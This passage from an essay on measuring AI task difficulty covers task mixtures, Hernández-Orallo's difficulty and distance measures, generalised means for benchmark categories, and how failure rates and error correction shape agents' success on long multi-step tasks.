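Something similar can happen in training. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) describes a small language model trained on an even mixture of easy and hard graph problems. The hard graphs had ten paths of ten nodes leading out from a centre, and the easy ones had five paths of two nodes. The model learned to solve the easy graphs by looking up a connection in a list. It never learned to solve the hard ones, so its reward levelled off near 0.5.

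The mix of easy and hard tasks in a benchmark determines how well an agent can score while failing all the hard ones. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent could score 91 percent without fixing any bug that developers expected to take a person more than an hour.

Giving each part its own pass mark prevents this, but an agent that does better on its worst task may do worse on average. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) trained a model on nine tasks, which were easy, medium and hard versions of three kinds of puzzle. Putting more weight on the task with the lowest accuracy raised that accuracy by up to 16 percent compared with a standard training method, but lowered the average over all nine.

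Vergara-Browne and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a looser tolerance can reduce a task's complexity. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, much as Hernández-Orallo does with the shortest acceptable policy. In their experiments, the program could use a language model, whose own length was not counted. With Olmo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits solved 72.2 percent of the mathematics problems. To reach 78.4 percent, they used a program of about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long. Both figures are upper limits on the shortest possible length, so the true ratio could be quite different.

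### When one task covers another

At zero tolerance, a policy for the mixture must be perfect on both parts, so α no longer matters as long as both parts occur. The simplest measure of difficulty is then the length of the shortest perfect policy. The full search-effort formula is less suitable because it includes the trials that confirm a policy, which may never end at zero tolerance.

Suppose task 1 has a difficulty of 20 bits and task 2 has a difficulty of 12 bits. Any policy that solves the mixture also solves task 1, so it can't be shorter than 20 bits. If the agent can easily tell the tasks apart, the shortest policy for the mixture isn't much longer than 32 bits, because the agent can store one policy for each task and use a few more bits to choose between them.

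Task 1 covers task 2 if a mixture of the two is no harder than task 1 alone, so one of the shortest policies for task 1 also solves task 2. For example, multiplying any two numbers probably covers squaring a number. If two tasks cover each other, they are equivalent.

The formula printed in Hernández-Orallo's paper instead requires the mixture's difficulty to be about α times that of task 1, for every α between 0 and 1. If task 1 has a difficulty of 20 bits and α is 0.5, the mixture would have a difficulty of 10 bits, which is impossible because it must be at least 20. The paper's explanation is that finding a policy for both tasks takes the same effort as finding one for task 1 alone. This fits the formula without α, so α was probably included by mistake.

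Hernández-Orallo also proposes treating two tasks as related when the difficulty of their mixture is about the weighted average of their separate difficulties. At zero tolerance, this works only for tasks of nearly equal difficulty. The average for an even mixture of the 20-bit and 12-bit tasks is 16 bits, but the mixture's difficulty is at least 20 bits however closely the tasks are related. Two 20-bit tasks have an average of 20 bits, and their mixture also has a difficulty of 20 bits if one shortest policy solves both.

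If difficulty includes running time, a mixture can be slightly easier than its harder part, because the formula uses the average number of steps per trial and the easy trials may take hardly any. An even mixture can at most halve the average, which lowers the difficulty by 1 bit. If only one trial in a thousand is hard, the difficulty can fall by up to about 10 bits.

### The distance between two tasks

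Hernández-Orallo defines the distance between two tasks as

2 × difficulty of their even mixture − difficulty of task 1 − difficulty of task 2.

If the 20-bit and 12-bit tasks are unrelated, their mixture has a difficulty of about 32 bits, and the distance between them is 2 × 32 − 20 − 12 = 32. If the harder task covers the easier one, the mixture has a difficulty of 20 bits, and the distance is 2 × 20 − 20 − 12 = 8.

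The distance is 8 rather than 0 because someone who can do only the easier task still has something to learn. Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019), in *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, measure each direction separately. Their tasks are sets of labelled data, such as pictures of cats and dogs. The distance from one task to another is roughly the complexity of the best model for both tasks minus the complexity of the best model for the starting task. Applied to policy lengths, the same subtraction gives:

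| | Unrelated tasks | The harder task covers the easier one |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the even mixture | 32 bits | 20 bits |
| Distance from the 20-bit task to the 12-bit task | 12 bits | 0 bits |
| Distance from the 12-bit task to the 20-bit task | 20 bits | 8 bits |
| Sum of the two distances | 32 bits | 8 bits |

Hernández-Orallo's distance is the sum, but the separate figures are more useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model trained on one task will easily learn another. Achille and colleagues calculated a version of their own distance for neural networks and found that it correlated with how easily a trained network learned a new task. They also note that ordinary training may fail to get a network from one task to another even when the two are close.

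A large distance doesn't show that two tasks are unrelated. When one task covers another, the distance between them is the difference in their difficulties, so a 20-bit task is about 20 bits from a trivial task it covers. It is just as far from a trivial task unrelated to it. A better test of relatedness is how much difficulty the easier task adds to the harder one. An easier task of 12 bits adds all 12 if the tasks are unrelated, and none if the harder task covers it.

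The distance can be negative if the tolerance is loose. Suppose the pass mark is 0.6, and the shortest acceptable policy is 5 bits long for task 1 and 20 bits long for task 2. The 5-bit policy scores 0.8 on task 1, and a 3-bit policy scores 0.4 on task 2. Combined, they take about 8 bits and average 0.6 on the even mixture, which is enough to pass. The distance is therefore about 2 × 8 − 5 − 20 = −9.

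Measuring distances for language models would require estimates of all three difficulties. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' method gives only upper limits, and subtracting upper limits can produce a distance that is too high or too low. Programs for different tasks can also share code. At least 65 percent of their 4,358-bit program was the script that loads and runs the model. A program for two tasks would need only one such script, so the difficulty of the mixture would be less than the sum of the two tasks' difficulties even if they had nothing else in common.

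### Telling the tasks apart

When the dot task is mixed with its opposite, in which the correct panel has more dots, an agent needs to know which task it faces. If a coloured border shows which rule applies, the mixture is hardly more difficult than either task alone, because a policy only has to count the dots and reverse its choice for one of the colours.

Without the border, every policy that picks a panel scores 0.5 on average, because each choice is right under one rule and wrong under the other. If an acceptable policy must score 1, no policy can solve the mixture. If the tolerance is instead measured from the best achievable score, every such policy is acceptable at zero tolerance, and the mixture is easier than either of its parts. The principle that a mixture is at least as hard as its harder part therefore assumes that a single policy can score perfectly on both parts.

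Achille and colleagues avoid this problem by labeling each item with the task it came from. Benchmark instructions usually identify the task too. When they don't, the difficulty of a mixture includes working out what the evaluator wants. Hernández-Orallo notes that this may take a lot of extra effort if the tasks look alike.

### Taking the easy sums out of addition

Hernández-Orallo illustrates decomposition with an addition task in which small numbers come up more often than large ones. Suppose one sum in ten has the form 0 + x. The task then splits into these sums, with a weight of 0.1, and all the others, with a weight of 0.9. The policy "copy the second number" solves every sum of the form 0 + x and might take 5 bits, while a general method of addition might take 40.

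Removing the sums of the form 0 + x leaves the task as hard as before, because the remaining sums still require the general method. That method also solves the easier sums, where the first number is 0, so the difficulty of the two kinds mixed together is 40 bits, not 45.

An addition task would be easier without the sums that require carrying, because an agent could then add each column separately. Evaluators could look for the source of a task's difficulty by leaving out one kind of instance at a time. However, they could miss it if two kinds require the same hard method. For example, sums that carry from the units column and sums that carry only from the tens column both require a rule for carrying, so removing either kind alone may hardly change the difficulty.

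If an evaluator splits the task of addition until each part is a single sum, the difficulty disappears, because a memorised answer solves each part.

### Can a task be broad?

Benchmark designers often want a broad test, but adding tasks to a mixture doesn't necessarily make it broader. For example, addition mixed with sums of the form 0 + x is no broader than addition alone. It may be better to call a task broad if it covers many others. A mixture that a single policy can solve always covers its own parts, so the informative check is whether it also covers tasks it doesn't contain.

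Hernández-Orallo applies this to psychological tests of arithmetic, which use a selection of operations to measure a general ability. The designers would have to check that the best policy for the selected operations also helps with the rest of arithmetic. A test of single-digit sums would fail this check, because a table of 100 answers would solve it.

This definition of breadth has two weaknesses. First, the number of tasks that a task covers depends on which tasks the evaluator lists, so adding fifty variants of addition to the list would make addition look much broader. Second, covering is defined by the shortest policies, but a real agent may use a different one. For example, an addition program could crash whenever the first number is 0 and work perfectly otherwise. Evaluators therefore still have to test agents on the tasks that the main task covers.

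A mixture may become broad in a stronger sense when it contains so many tasks that a policy that learns them needs fewer bits than one that stores a method for each. Suppose a mixture contains 1,000 unrelated tasks of 20 bits each, so storing a policy for each takes 20,000 bits in total. If agents keep their memory and have plenty of trials, a 5,000-bit policy that learns each task from its scores may be acceptable at a small tolerance. Adding more tasks that this policy can learn would then not increase the mixture's difficulty. Hernández-Orallo suggests that general search procedures like this may be good policies for very large tasks, but leaves open whether breadth is a meaningful property of a task.

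### Averaging a benchmark's categories

When a benchmark weights its categories equally, an agent's average category score is its expected score on an even mixture of the categories. A high average can therefore hide a category that the agent fails completely. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, gives the example of GPT-5, which averaged 58 percent across ten cognitive abilities but scored 0 on storing long-term memories.

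Fourati proposes using a family of averages that differ in how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. For n scores, the generalised mean is

((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give more influence to the weakest scores. The table shows the results for the agent that scored 0.8 on one task and 0.4 on the other, and for GPT-5.

| Type of average | Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 | GPT-5 |
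|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (p = 1) | 0.60 | 58% |
| Geometric (p approaches 0) | 0.57 | 16% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0.53 | 0% |
| Lowest score (p approaches −∞) | 0.40 | 0% |

The lowest score is the strictest of these, but it changes only when the agent improves in its weakest category. Fourati therefore averages the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24 percent. GPT-5's results on the hard puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 ranged from about 10 to 18 percent, which is closer to 24 percent than to 58 percent. This is weak evidence for the averaged score, because an agent can do badly on a hard benchmark for many reasons besides uneven abilities.

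The 24 percent also depends on the arbitrary number Fourati substitutes for scores of zero, since a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. Fourati uses one millionth. Using one thousandth would roughly double GPT-5's geometric mean, from 16 to 31 percent.

The ordinary average is still useful for predicting an agent's success on work with the same mix of tasks, but it is a poor measure of breadth, especially if the categories overlap. If a benchmark had two equally weighted categories, general addition and sums of the form 0 + x, a program that only copied the second number would score more than 50 percent. Separate category scores would show that it fails most general addition.

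### Splitting a task by its mechanisms

Belenchia's thesis instead splits tasks using diagrams of causes and effects. One example is opening a bicycle lock with a known three-digit code. Each digit has its own wheel, which turns without moving the others, so the task has three subgoals. If a single wheel showed the first two digits together, as every number from 00 to 99, the task would have two subgoals.

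Hernández-Orallo's decomposition would instead divide the locks into groups, such as those whose code begins with 0 and the rest, but the agent would still have to open a whole lock in every trial. Belenchia's method divides the work within a trial, and the agent must complete every part. Suppose an agent can turn only two of the three wheels. If it has to set one randomly chosen wheel in each trial, it succeeds two thirds of the time, but if it has to open the lock, it fails unless the third wheel already shows the right digit.

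Belenchia combines tasks by merging their diagrams. A variable that appears in both becomes a single variable, and if one task takes as given something the other controls, an arrow connects them. For example, heating a room takes the supply of electricity as given, while running a generator controls it, so merging their diagrams would add an arrow from the generator to the heater.

Belenchia argues that this way of splitting tasks is objective because it follows independent mechanisms. The result still depends on how detailed the diagram is, since showing every gear in the lock would produce more subgoals. The thesis also gives no formula for the difficulty of a combined task. Hernández-Orallo's theory defines it, but applying the definition requires the shortest policies, which nobody knows for most real tasks. For parts done in sequence, Thórisson and colleagues suggest multiplying the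 chances that random actions would complete each part, which gives 1 in 1,000 for three wheels with ten digits each.

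## Does a long task become harder simply because it has more steps?

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks. Suppose it has a 99 percent chance of completing each step, the steps are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then has a 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, chance of completing 100 steps, and an even chance of completing about 69. In general, if the success probability for each step is p, the agent completes a chain of ln(s) / ln(p) steps with probability s. Raising p from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore increases the number of steps it has an even chance of completing from about 69 to 693.

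An agent is much more likely to finish a long task if it can correct its mistakes. Suppose it notices every error and can retry each failed step once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The agent now completes a 100-step task 99 percent of the time, and its chance of success doesn't fall to 50 percent until about 6,900 steps. Kwa and colleagues thought that better recovery from mistakes was one of the main reasons time horizons had grown.

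### A half-life for agents

METR's results include how long each task takes a person, but not how many steps it has. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent fails at a constant rate for each minute a person would need. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, equal to its 50 percent time horizon. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25 percent chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord suggested that this may be because long tasks consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the task.

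METR's data can test this proposal, which predicts that the 80 percent horizon should be ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322 times the 50 percent horizon, or about 3.1 times shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But Kwa and colleagues reported that 80 percent horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50 percent horizons across the models they tested. The human testers' results differed even more from a constant rate. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply a success rate of 6 percent at 12 hours, but it was actually above 20 percent.

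Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change:

success probability = e^(−(t/c)^k).

Here t is the human completion time and c sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as t increases if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. A fivefold gap between the two horizons corresponds to a k of about 0.7. Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this analysis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate.

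The Weibull curve fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with each fitting better for seven models. But the two curves give very different estimates at high success rates. Ord notes that the 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long with the Weibull curve, and the data can't show which estimate is right.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

These curves compare short tasks with long ones, so they can show a falling failure rate even if the rate within every task is constant. A falling rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent becomes more reliable as it works through a task. Suppose half the tasks of every length are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a constant half-life of 10 minutes on the hard tasks and 4 hours on the easy ones. The curve for all the tasks together would still show a falling failure rate.

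| Human completion time | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 62% | 98% | 80% |
| 34 minutes | 9% | 91% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 84% | 43% |
| 2 hours | 0% | 71% | 35% |

The average success rate falls to 80 percent at 7 minutes and to 50 percent at 34 minutes, about five times as long. It falls only from 43 to 35 percent between one hour and two, whereas a single constant failure rate would lower it to 18 percent. The decline is slow because nearly all the successes on one-hour tasks come from easy tasks.

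Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of constant failure rates can always produce a curve of the kind METR fits if the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent one. A fivefold gap meets this condition. The same curve could also come from tasks in which the failure rate rises, so Hamilton's estimates don't show that agents become more reliable as a task goes on.

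Part of the gap may also come from how METR fits its curve. METR found that occasional failures on very short tasks flatten the curve and widen the gap between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons. When it counted every attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. This cut the ratio between them from roughly ten to about four.

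Repeated trials provide more information than the curve alone. If each task has its own constant failure rate, two trials of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one trial of a two-hour task with the same rate. The chance that both one-hour trials succeed should therefore equal the average success rate at two hours. In the example above, both are 35 percent. If both one-hour trials succeed more often than the two-hour tasks do, the risk must grow faster than the length of the task.

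Zhao found evidence of this faster growth for all five of the strongest models on METR's original tasks, and for nine of the ten strongest on the newer set. But the evidence was inconclusive for all ten models when Zhao used only the newer tasks with measured human times. Even if the result holds, it could mean either that risk rises during a task or that longer tasks are harder from the start, and final results generally can't show which.

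### The same steps in a longer task

Zhao gave language models the same steps in a short task and a long one. Each model started with a single digit, then repeatedly multiplied the current value by a number from one list and added a number from another. For Qwen3-8B, the short task had 24 steps, and the long one had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model attempted 100 problems eight times at each length, and got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short trials but only 573 of 800 long ones. For gpt-oss-20b, the tasks had 48 and 96 steps, and success on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer task.

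The extra steps therefore made the earlier steps harder, contrary to the independent-steps model. For Qwen3-8B, most of the effect came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. Qwen3-8B made more mistakes with the longer lists even when it had to calculate only the first 24 results. When Zhao gave it the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to about that of the short task.

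Unrelated tasks can also interfere with each other. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues, 2026) took graduate-level science questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put ten of them in one prompt. Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points, and the smaller models tested lost more.

The models also reasoned less about each question when a prompt contained more of them. In a typical case, each question in a prompt with n questions got about n^(−0.54) times as much reasoning as it would on its own, or about 29 percent as much with ten questions. This did the most harm on questions that normally took a lot of reasoning and little on easy ones. It doesn't seem to explain Zhao's result, because Qwen3-8B wrote more per step in the longer task, averaging 195 tokens instead of 144.

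### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent may also fail a long task because it chose the wrong steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) removed this possibility by supplying the plan. Each language model had a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total. When they answered without reasoning, most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

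Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation grew. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the model's earlier answers to control what share were wrong. Even when the history was completely correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length itself had an effect. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy further. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models trained to predict likely text tend to continue an error-filled conversation with more errors. A retry that also deletes the wrong answer should therefore help such a model more than the independent-steps calculation predicts.

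Larger models were just as prone to this effect, but models that reasoned before answering were not. Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without it, while R1, the reasoning version, completed over 100. GPT-5 completed more than 2,100, and the next best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 432. These results are from 2025, but they show that the number of steps a model can complete can change greatly even when each step is easy.

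### A million moves without an error

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In earlier tests, leading language models usually succeeded with five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed with more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) completed the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

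Their system makes a separate call to a language model for each move and gives it only the information needed for that move. A long history therefore can't distract the model, and there are no earlier mistakes for it to imitate. The system also asks for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer. It discards answers with warning signs such as a faulty format, which may indicate faulty reasoning. If the correct answer has probability p and there is only one possible wrong answer, the vote is correct with probability

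p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p at 99 percent, a lead of four votes is enough for a million moves:

| Lead required | Errors per move | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | 1 in 100 | practically 0 |
| 2 votes | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 |
| 3 votes | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 votes | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

A four-vote lead takes only about four answers per move on average, because the model is usually right. Voting on complete solutions wouldn't work, since the system would almost never get a correct solution to vote for.

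The method works only if the correct answer is the most likely one at every step. If the model chooses correctly only 40 percent of the time on some step and makes the same mistake otherwise, requiring a four-vote lead lowers its chance of success there to 16 percent, and an error on one step is enough to ruin the whole solution. Someone also has to divide the task into steps beforehand, which is easy for the Tower of Hanoi but not for fixing a bug whose cause is unknown.

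*LEAD* (2026) also tests making a separate call for each move on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n pieces swap places in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Ten pieces on each side require 120 moves, compared with 1,023 for ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Comparing the puzzles can help show whether a model fails because there are many moves or because some moves are hard.

### How splitting a task helps the search

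When an agent has to find a solution by trial and error, splitting the task can save even more effort. Suppose a lock has 20 switches and one correct setting. There are 2^20 = 1,048,576 settings to try. If a light comes on when the first ten switches are right, the agent needs at most 1,024 tries for each half, or 2,048 in total. Measured by search effort, the difficulty falls from 20 bits to 11. Without the light, knowing that the lock has two halves wouldn't help, because the agent couldn't tell when it had solved one of them.

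A subgoal is a result that the agent tries to reach on the way to its goal. For the kernS repair, a useful subgoal is to write a short program that reproduces the crash. The agent can check that the program works before it knows how to repair the bug. A subgoal that the agent can't check, such as "understand the code", doesn't narrow the search in the same way.

Researchers in reinforcement learning also use options, which are policies for parts of a task that an agent can reuse. An option specifies where it can start, what to do and when to stop. For a robot in a building, "go to the nearest door" could be an option that starts in any room and stops at a door. If a route takes 20 moves and each can go in four directions, there are about 1.1 trillion possible sequences of moves. If the robot instead chooses among four options that each cover five moves, it only has to choose four times, which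 gives 4^4 = 256 sequences. This shorter search is only useful if one of those sequences reaches the goal.

A checkpoint is a saved state to which the agent can return after a mistake. Suppose an agent has to complete 1,000 steps, succeeds at each with a probability of 99 percent and notices every mistake at once. If each mistake sends it back to the start, it will need about 2.3 million steps on average. If it saves a checkpoint after every ten steps and returns to the latest one after each mistake, it will need about 1,057. Programmers do something similar when they save a working version of their code before changing it. But if the agent saves a checkpoint after a mistake it hasn't noticed, returning to that checkpoint won't undo the mistake.

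### What partial credit measures

Evaluators can also use checkpoints to award partial credit, which is most useful when a task is so long that almost every agent fails it. On a chain of 1,000 steps, an agent with 99 percent accuracy per step and one with 98 percent will both almost certainly fail. But on average, the first will complete about 10 percent of the chain before its first mistake and the second about 5 percent, a difference that partial credit would show.

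A model's score on a long task depends on what the evaluator counts. Suppose a model adds 100 numbers in Sinha and colleagues' test and makes one mistake, on the fifth addition. Every total from the fifth onwards is wrong, so it scores 4 percent if the evaluator counts correct totals. It scores 99 percent if the evaluator counts correct additions, because it added each later number correctly to the wrong total. It scores zero if only the final total counts. The share of correct additions best measures how well the model adds, but someone who needs the answer cares whether the final total is right.

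The score also depends on how the evaluator divides the task into parts. If a repair consists of nine routine commands and one difficult edit, and each earns a point, an agent can score 90 percent without being able to fix any bugs. Giving the edit more weight would help, but the evaluator would first have to know which part was difficult.

### When scores on the parts don't predict the whole

Multiplying the success rates of a task's parts gives the success rate of the whole only if the parts fail independently. Suppose a task has ten parts and an agent succeeds at each 80 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the agent completes the task 11 percent of the time. If they all have the same cause, such as a computer that fails to start in one trial out of five, the agent completes the task 80 percent of the time. If the failures are spread out so that at least one part fails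 in every trial, the agent never completes the task.

Retries also help less when an agent keeps failing the same tasks. In METR's tests, GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its time horizon and never solved another third. If it solves the rest half the time, its overall success rate is 50 percent. A second attempt would raise that rate to 58 percent, compared with 75 percent if failures were independent. More attempts could not raise it above 67 percent, because a third of the tasks are never solved.

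Tests of individual steps also don't measure whether an agent can choose the right steps. Suppose an agent carries out a correct plan 95 percent of the time but finds one only 60 percent of the time. It will complete the task in 57 percent of trials, but an evaluator who supplies the plan will measure a 95 percent success rate. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan in order to measure execution alone. Similarly, Zhao's model did well on the second half of the calculation when it was given the correct intermediate value, but an agent working alone would have to produce that value and determine that it was correct.

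Finally, parts that work separately may not work together. One agent might write a function that returns a time in seconds, while another writes one that expects minutes. Both functions can pass their own tests and still give the wrong result when combined. In the lock example, suppose 32 settings of the first ten switches turn on the light, but only one of them is part of the combination that opens the lock. The agent may have to try all 1,024 settings of the other ten switches with each of the 32, so the maximum rises from 2,048 tries to 33,792.

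An evaluator can measure some of these effects by testing the same parts separately and within the whole task. Zhao recommends recording whether each trial is still correct at checkpoints chosen in advance, and running some instances at two lengths with the same opening steps. If agents do worse on those steps in the longer version, the extra length has made them harder.
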